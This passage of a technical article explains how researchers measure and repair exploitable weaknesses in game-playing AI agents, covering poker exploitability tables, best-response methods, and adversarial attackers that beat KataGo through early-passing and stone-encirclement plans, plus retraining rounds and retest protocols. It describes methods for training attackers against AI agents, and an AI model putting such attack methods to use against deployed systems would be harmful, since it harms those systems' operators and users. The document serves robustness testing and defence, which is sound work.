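| Rarely folds | 0.096 | 0.375 | 26% |
| Always bets | 0.111 | 0.333 | 33% |
| Bluffs with the jack, calls with the queen | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0% |
| Nit | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0% |
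| Always bets and calls with the queen | 0.166 | 0.217 | 76% |

The player in the last row loses the most to perfect play but is the least exploitable of the seven. A tester who used an equilibrium player as the standard opponent would have ranked this player the weakest and found nothing wrong with the nit.

The next table compares the adaptive agent from *AlphaExploitem*, with and without access to earlier hands, and an equilibrium player. Each share is roughly the average winnings divided by the average maximum for that group of opponents.

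| Opponents | With earlier hands | Earlier hands hidden | Equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, seen in training | 94% | 22% | 19% |
| Kuhn, new | 49% | 15% | 19% |
| Leduc, seen in training | 72% | 35% | 27% |
| Leduc, new | 60% | 27% | 28% |

With the earlier hands hidden, the same network did little better than the equilibrium player, and slightly worse against new opponents. Most of its success therefore came from using the earlier hands to adapt to each opponent. The drop from 94% to 49% in Kuhn poker also suggests that it was better at recognising some training opponents than at working out how to respond to unfamiliar ones.

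Average winnings across a group depend most on the opponents who can lose the most. The player that never bets or calls accounts for over a third of the total that could be won from the seven opponents in the first table. Against new Kuhn opponents, the agent's average winnings barely changed during training, but its average share of the maximum it could win from each opponent rose steadily, because it was improving against players who could lose only a little. Shares become mostly noise when the maximum is close to zero. For this reason, the study's share calculations exclude one new Kuhn player with a near-equilibrium strategy and a maximum of 0.001 chips.

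### Checking agents that beat fixed opponents

Exact best responses can also expose a flaw that an agent's training opponents never exploited. Li and colleagues had a language model write and revise search programs, and kept the versions that scored well against a fixed opponent. Once the programs had mastered that opponent, the best program replaced it. The resulting search methods ranked first on average against 15 established ones across 50 games.

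The selection did not use exploitability, so measuring it was an independent check. In Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice, the new search method on its own was less exploitable than the standard one. In Leduc poker, it was less exploitable with 100 simulated games per decision than the standard method was with 1,000. By this measure, selecting for results against particular opponents had also improved the worst case.

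However, adding the evolved component that guesses hidden cards or dice to the otherwise complete agent raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice, even though guessing made little difference on average in some of the comparisons. An opponent who knows how the agent guesses can act to mislead it.

*AlphaExploitem* reports that in Leduc, a random player is exploitable for 2.38 chips a hand, and one that folds to almost every bet for 1.09. If both studies count chips in the same way, the complete agent, at 1.21, was more exploitable than the player that folds to almost every bet. The agent's designers could learn this only because Leduc is small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly.

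### Where the measures agree

Exact, local and learned best responses agree most closely when the agent's mistakes are simple. Timbers and colleagues compared the three methods against hold'em agents that ignore their cards. The table shows each method's winnings as a share of the exact maximum an opponent could win.

| Player under test | Local best response | Learned best response |
|---|---|---|
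| Limit, always calls | 99% | 97% |
| Limit, chooses at random | 65% | 90% |
| No-limit, always calls | 98% | 99% |
| No-limit, calls or raises at random | 49% | 95% |

The no-limit shares are based on an estimated maximum of 50 big blinds a hand. This estimate is probably too high for the player that calls or raises at random, which would make the true shares higher. Local best response does well against constant calling because its formula assumes that everyone will check or call to the end. When that assumption fails, it can miss half of the possible winnings. The learned method also recovered at least 95% of the maximum from random players in nearly all the other games tested, including small versions of the board game Scotland Yard.

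Good agreement on such players is a necessary check but weak evidence about strong agents. A player that always calls makes the same mistake in every hand, so any method will soon find it. KataGo made its encirclement mistake only in positions that an attacker had to learn to build over a hundred moves.

An approximate best response can only understate a weakness, because no legal policy can win more on average than the exact best response. Limiting the responder to certain bets can also only lower the estimate, since a player with more choices can always ignore the extra ones. If several methods give different figures for one agent, the highest is therefore closest to the true value.

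This applies to true averages. A measured average can be too high by luck, especially if it is the best of several, so it needs confirming on new games.

Understated figures are also unreliable for comparing agents. If local best response wins 400 from one program and 300 from another, the second could still be more exploitable, because both figures are minimums and the second program's true exploitability could be 3,000.

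## Altering the agent to test and repair the weakness

A trained attacker's wins show that an agent can be beaten and give clues about why. Researchers can test a suspected cause directly by changing one thing about the agent and replaying the match against the same, unchanged attacker. If the losses stop while the agent's ordinary strength stays the same, the altered part was necessary for those losses. Developers can check a repair the same way, but the result applies only to that attacker.

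### Stopping KataGo from passing early

Wang and colleagues tested how their passing attacker won by allowing KataGo to pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it could no longer lose. The attacker had won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but it lost all 1,600 games after this change.

A general improvement in KataGo's play can't explain this. The protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the normal version without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits, so the rule made KataGo slightly weaker. Reversing such a one-sided match through strength alone would take a gain of about 2,000 Elo points, even on cautious estimates of both win rates. KataGo's early passes were therefore necessary for the attacker's wins.

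The experiment identified the cause of those losses but did not make KataGo safe. Further training against the protected version produced the encircling attacker. The rule also created the weakness in standoffs that another attacker found. In one such position, the normal KataGo passes at 128 visits and wins by 8.5 points, while the protected version has to move and ends up 25.5 points behind. A tester who alters an agent should therefore also try any new attacker on the original version, as Wang and colleagues did with the encircling attacker.

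### Do the encirclement losses share a cause?

No simple rule stops KataGo from misjudging a ring of its own stones, so the evidence for a common cause is less direct. Part of it comes from KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning. In games it loses to the encircling attacker, this estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the attacker captures the ring. If KataGo were simply being outplayed, its estimate would be more likely to fall gradually. The attacker's own estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

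KataGo made a similar error in the passing games, but a neural network can avoid it. Near the end of those games, when KataGo badly misjudged the final score, the attacker's much smaller network was typically off by less than two points. Unlike KataGo, the attacker had trained on such positions.

#### Replaying the decisive positions

More search reduces the encircling attacker's win rate, but this may not be because KataGo judges rings better. When KataGo searches more, the attacker predicts its replies less accurately, and KataGo might also build fewer rings. To exclude both explanations, the team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. The researchers then varied only the amount of search.

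At 1,600 visits, the setting used in the games, KataGo preferred a losing move in all ten positions. It preferred a winning move in five of them at 50,000 visits and in eight at 500,000, so most of these losses came from a misjudgement that enough search can correct. The fully trained attacker partly offset the extra search by setting traps that began more moves before the capture. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when the earlier attacker played KataGo with much less search.

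#### Changing a single stone

Another test compares two positions that differ by one stone, so that only one contains a complete ring. Wang and colleagues looked at how KataGo's network processed such a pair. Each layer of the network produces many channels, which are grids of numbers covering the board. The two positions produced similar numbers up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26.

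The researchers then gave the ring position to a later KataGo network that had trained on encirclements. Its values in those channels differed from the original network's in much the same way that the original's values changed when the ring was broken. This links the channels to the weakness but does not prove that they cause it. A stronger test would overwrite only those channels in the original network with their values from the position without a ring, and check whether its evaluation of the ring position became correct.

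Researchers can also test a one-stone change by comparing the program's evaluations before and after it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) constructed a ring on an 11×11 board for a Go program they had trained themselves. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. After they moved one stone to break the ring, it gave White 1.7%. The program judged this nearly identical position correctly, so its error depended on the ring. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly too.

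#### Boards too small for the plan

If the losses depend on a ring, they should disappear when the board is too small to build one. The encircling attacker fails on boards smaller than 12×12, which fits this prediction, especially since the passing attacker wins on every size from 7×7 upwards. However, limited practice on small boards could also explain the failure.

Later attackers from Tseng and colleagues did win on 7×7 and 8×8 boards, but through ordinary play as Black. The compensation points at those sizes favour Black so strongly that KataGo always wins as Black against itself. A tester who counted wins without watching the games could have mistaken these wins for evidence of the same weakness.

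### Transfer to other programs

If several programs share a flaw, an attacker trained against one of them should win some games against the others. Wang and colleagues tested their encircling attacker, without further training, on Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move and on ELF OpenGo at 80,000. The attacker's search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so its predictions were often wrong.

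| Opponent | Attacker's wins | Win rate | 95% interval | Chance of this many wins if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | about 3% to 12% | 0.006% |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | about 1% to 8% | 1.5% |

These win rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, and an ordinary player of its strength should almost never beat either program. Luck is a poor explanation for both results if such a player would win at most 1% of games, but if the baseline were 5%, the player would be expected to win about seven games against each program, and the attacker's results would be unremarkable.

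The argument therefore depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues support theirs by noting that even the best human players almost never beat these programs. A weaker version of ELF OpenGo, also at 80,000 visits, won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. But losing all 20 games is consistent with a professional win rate of up to 17%, so a 3.5% win rate would not be surprising for a professional, though it is for a program of novice rank.

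For a better baseline, an ordinary novice-level program could play a few hundred games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo under the same conditions. The tester should also check whether captured rings decided the attacker's 13 wins. In this case, people have already provided better evidence by beating both programs with the encirclement plan.

### Retraining KataGo on encirclements

The share of KataGo's self-play games that start from encirclement positions grew from 0.08% in December 2022 to a few tenths of a percent, as Go players found other kinds of ring. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits. Even without search, the new network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against that attacker, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website.

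The old attacker's decline is further evidence that its wins depended on rings. It is weaker evidence than the passing experiment, because the new network was also larger and had trained on millions more ordinary games.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% over 400 games at 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by encirclement, with small changes in execution. KataGo had learned to defend against the earlier version of the attacker but not to recognise rings in general.

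Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on networks from December 2023 and May 2024. Since the fix began, these had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training as the May 2023 network. In the table, extra training is what the researchers added to an existing attacker, and total training also includes the training of that earlier attacker. The percentages in brackets show this total as a share of the training used for the KataGo network under attack.

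| KataGo network | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Extra training, GPU-days | Total training, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits; 17.5% at 100,000 | 1,155 | 3,378 (13%) |
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 | 4,476 (13%) |
| December 2023, different plan | not reported | 91% at 512 | 1,697 | 1,861 (6%) |
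| May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 293 | 3,671 (9%) |

The plan in the third row does not use a ring. Tseng and colleagues started that attacker from an early version that had not yet learned encirclement, hoping it would explore more widely. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the attacker's dead groups survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. The mistake is easier to correct with search, and the attacker's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits.

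In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both December attackers to the training games. By May, the encircling attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the two-stone attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But an older encircling attacker, after another 293 GPU-days of training, built larger, oblong rings and beat the May network in most games even at 65,536 visits.

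### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

One possible objection is that KataGo's developer used too few encirclement games. He wanted to keep KataGo strong in normal play, and a fraction of a percent is a small dose. Tseng and colleagues tested a much larger one. Starting from the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, they ran nine rounds with two steps each:

1. They trained KataGo against a fixed copy of the latest attacker in 18% of games and against itself in the rest, until its results stopped improving.
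2. They trained the attacker against the new KataGo, until it won most of its games at a chosen search level or had used up its computing budget.

Each new version of KataGo soon beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept its defences against earlier attackers, probably because those attackers' games stayed in its training data. However, the training somewhat weakened the final version in normal play. The original 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

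Tseng and colleagues attacked the final version with three attackers. They continued training the one from the previous round and trained two others that had never met any of the intermediate versions. One of these two started from the early version without encirclement, and the other started from Wang's finished encircling attacker.

| New attacker's starting point | Win rate at lower search | Win rate at higher search | Extra training, GPU-days | Total training, GPU-days |
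|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from round eight | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 | 1,005 | 7,337 (26%) |
| Early attacker without encirclement | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 1,237 | 1,401 (5%) |
| Original encircling attacker | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 211 | 2,434 (9%) |

For comparison, the round-eight attacker won about 3% of its training games against this version at 300 visits. All three new attackers won by capturing rings, including the one that started without that plan. It makes KataGo build a ring held together by several normally strong connections, then threatens one of them. KataGo could save the ring by capturing any of several exposed stones, but it repairs the connection instead and loses the whole ring.

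These variations make little difference to a human player. The defender can usually escape by capturing the small group inside the ring in time, and someone who knows how to stop one version could almost certainly stop the others. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the study, KataGo's developer also classed these later attacks as encirclements and warned against concluding much from which version an attacker happens to learn.

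The results don't support the idea that KataGo failed to learn about rings mainly because too little of its training covered them. A share of 18% produced a good defence against each known attacker, but still not a general one. The larger share may have helped at high search, since neither of the two separate attackers won more than 5% of games at 4,096 visits. However, the attacker from the final round shows that there were still ways to win at that level of search.

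### Replacing the type of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network may learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the method fails on large rings. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the mistake.

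Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer to play Go entirely through self-play, using 563 GPU-days of compute. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the best humans. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

The original encircling attacker won only 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. It had trained only on KataGo, so this result was weak evidence that the new program was much more robust than the 2022 KataGo. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the new program, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This extra training took less compute than training the program itself, but the attacker's total, 2,632 GPU-days, was more than four times the program's.

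The researchers also trained a small convolutional network with the same method as a control. The attacker that had adapted to the vision transformer also beat this network, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers. Both programs developed the weakness early in training, and it tended to grow as they became stronger. The vision transformer was slightly less vulnerable than a convolutional network of the same strength.

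The weakness can therefore occur without convolution. A different or much deeper network might still avoid it, but Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the self-play all these programs share. When both players judge rings in the same wrong way, neither has a reason to attack one, and neither ever loses a game because of the error.

One of the professional games suggests how self-play can leave such gaps. The vision transformer lost it after misplaying an opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. KataGo's developer had fixed the same problem in early versions by adding positions from that opening to the training games, but the vision transformer trained without them. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that prepared positions can correct an agent's play in a narrow opening sequence, even though they have not done so for a pattern with as many variations as the ring.

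### Training against a population

In the nine rounds, each attacker learned from its predecessor, and all of them used rings. Training against a population is meant to produce more variety by giving the agent many different opponents at once.

The best-known example is the league that trained AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2019. It had three kinds of player:

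- Main agents, which had to do well against everyone, including past versions of all players.
- Main exploiters, which trained only to beat the main agents.
- League exploiters, which looked for weaknesses shared across the whole league.

The league regularly saved fixed copies of its players as future opponents. After saving a main exploiter, it reset that player to a network trained on human games, which gave the next exploiter a chance to find a different plan. Main agents played more often against opponents they kept losing to, so they kept facing an exploit until they could deal with it. In one of the weightings used, the chance of selecting an opponent was proportional to (1 − *x*)², where *x* is the main agent's win rate against it. If a main agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 10% of games, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so it plays the last one about three-quarters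 of the time.

In 2022, Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave tested whether training an agent against a population of opponents makes it harder to exploit. They suspected that earlier defences had failed because the agents trained against too few kinds of attacker. In two simple simulated games, they trained agents this way, then froze each one and measured how much training a new attacker needed to succeed against it. Attackers needed more training when the agent had trained against a population, and larger populations were associated with more protection.

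The experiment used the right kind of test because the final attackers were new. But it showed only that successful attacks took longer, not that the agent became immune, and the games were far simpler than Go. Wang and colleagues also warn that such methods need more computation than ordinary self-play. In the nine rounds on KataGo, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train the defenders and 5,114, about 18 times as many, to train the attackers. A population would need many attackers, so it may only be practical if researchers find a way to train them with less computation.

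### Is the weakness lasting or getting harder to exploit?

The results above have two possible readings. On one, KataGo has never lost the weakness, because every version tested still fell to an encirclement. On the other, the repairs are working slowly by making each attack more expensive. Tseng and colleagues propose three standards that help to separate these claims:

- **Human standard:** the agent does not make game-losing mistakes that an ordinary skilled person would avoid.
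- **Training cost:** an attacker needs a great deal of computation to learn to beat it.
- **Benefit from search:** the agent quickly overcomes the attack when it searches more.

Judged by the human standard, there is strong evidence that the weakness lasted. All the repaired networks still made mistakes that a capable amateur could easily avoid, and Pelrine reproduced encirclements by hand against two of them, the December 2023 KataGo network and the vision transformer.

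The evidence on how much training an attack needs is mixed. Wang and colleagues' original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues put this at 10% of KataGo's training, using a higher estimate of KataGo's compute than Wang and colleagues did. The encircling attackers of 2023 and 2024 took more training in total, and most won less often. Their developers say in *Beyond the Board* that the repaired networks were harder to attack. But of the three later KataGo networks, the May 2024 one took the least extra training to beat, even though it had the most protection.

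The extra compute matters most for an attacker starting from an existing attack program, while the total compute matters for one starting from nothing. Both figures depend on how the attacker was trained as well as on how hard the target is to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suspect that their December attacker needed so much compute partly because it trained in many small stages and settled on a narrow plan that was hard to improve. They also stopped training the May 2024 attacker while it was still improving.

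To measure the benefit from search, the researchers compared how quickly extra visits helped a repaired network against an attacker and against a copy of itself whose visits stayed fixed. Extra visits helped every network more slowly against its strongest attacker than against its own copy. Search worked well against the two-stone plan and the two separate attackers from the nine-round experiment, so these repairs provided some protection.

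There is much better evidence that the weakness persists than that KataGo is becoming impractical to attack. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that much more training on encirclements might make it so. The networks from December 2023 and May 2024 partly tested that idea, and both still lost most games at 4,096 visits.

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo had just begun releasing, so their results can't show whether KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 still have the weakness. Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026 doesn't show this either, because he prepared to protect a handicap lead, not to build rings.

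### Retesting after a repair

KataGo's history suggests testing a repair first by replaying the old opponent, then by letting a new opponent adapt to the altered program. Replaying the old opponent takes little compute, and if it still wins, the repair has failed. But a win over the old opponent is almost no evidence that the repair is general. In the tests described above, the old attackers won less than 6% of their games against each altered program, and new attackers then won more than half their games against most of those programs.

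The new attacker should train against a frozen copy of the repaired agent. At least one run should continue from the old attacker, which is the quickest way to find a variation of the same plan. Another should start from an early or untrained network, because a finished attacker tends to keep its plan. The two-stone weakness was found only by a run of this second kind.

| Old attacker | Adapted or new attacker | Conclusion |
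|---|---|---|
| Still wins | No need to test yet | The repair failed |
| Loses | Wins through a variation of the old plan | The repair covers only some forms of the weakness |
| Loses | Wins through a different plan | The old weakness may be gone, but the agent has another |
| Loses | Loses | No weakness found with this method and budget |

The second row describes KataGo's retraining, and the third describes the rule against early passing. A result in the last row is meaningful only if the new attacker has a realistic training budget. The successful attacks on repaired programs took between 211 and 1,697 GPU-days of extra training, so a failure after 50 would be weak evidence that the repair worked. Progress can also be sudden. Wang's original attacker improved very little for several hundred GPU-days before it found a plan that worked against high search.

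A tester should train attackers at search settings that the available compute allows, but measure the results across the whole range that the agent will use. Tseng and colleagues trained most of their attackers against an agent using at most 512 or 1,024 visits, because games against a slower opponent take more compute. Some of the resulting plans still worked at 65,536 visits, while others had almost stopped working at 4,096.

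The repaired agent should also play a normal match against its old version to measure any loss of strength. The nine rounds of training lowered KataGo's rating by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, which may be acceptable for a program that was already far above human level. The passing rule lowered the rating much less, but it made KataGo lose standoffs it would otherwise have won. An attacker found that fault only by training against the repaired version.
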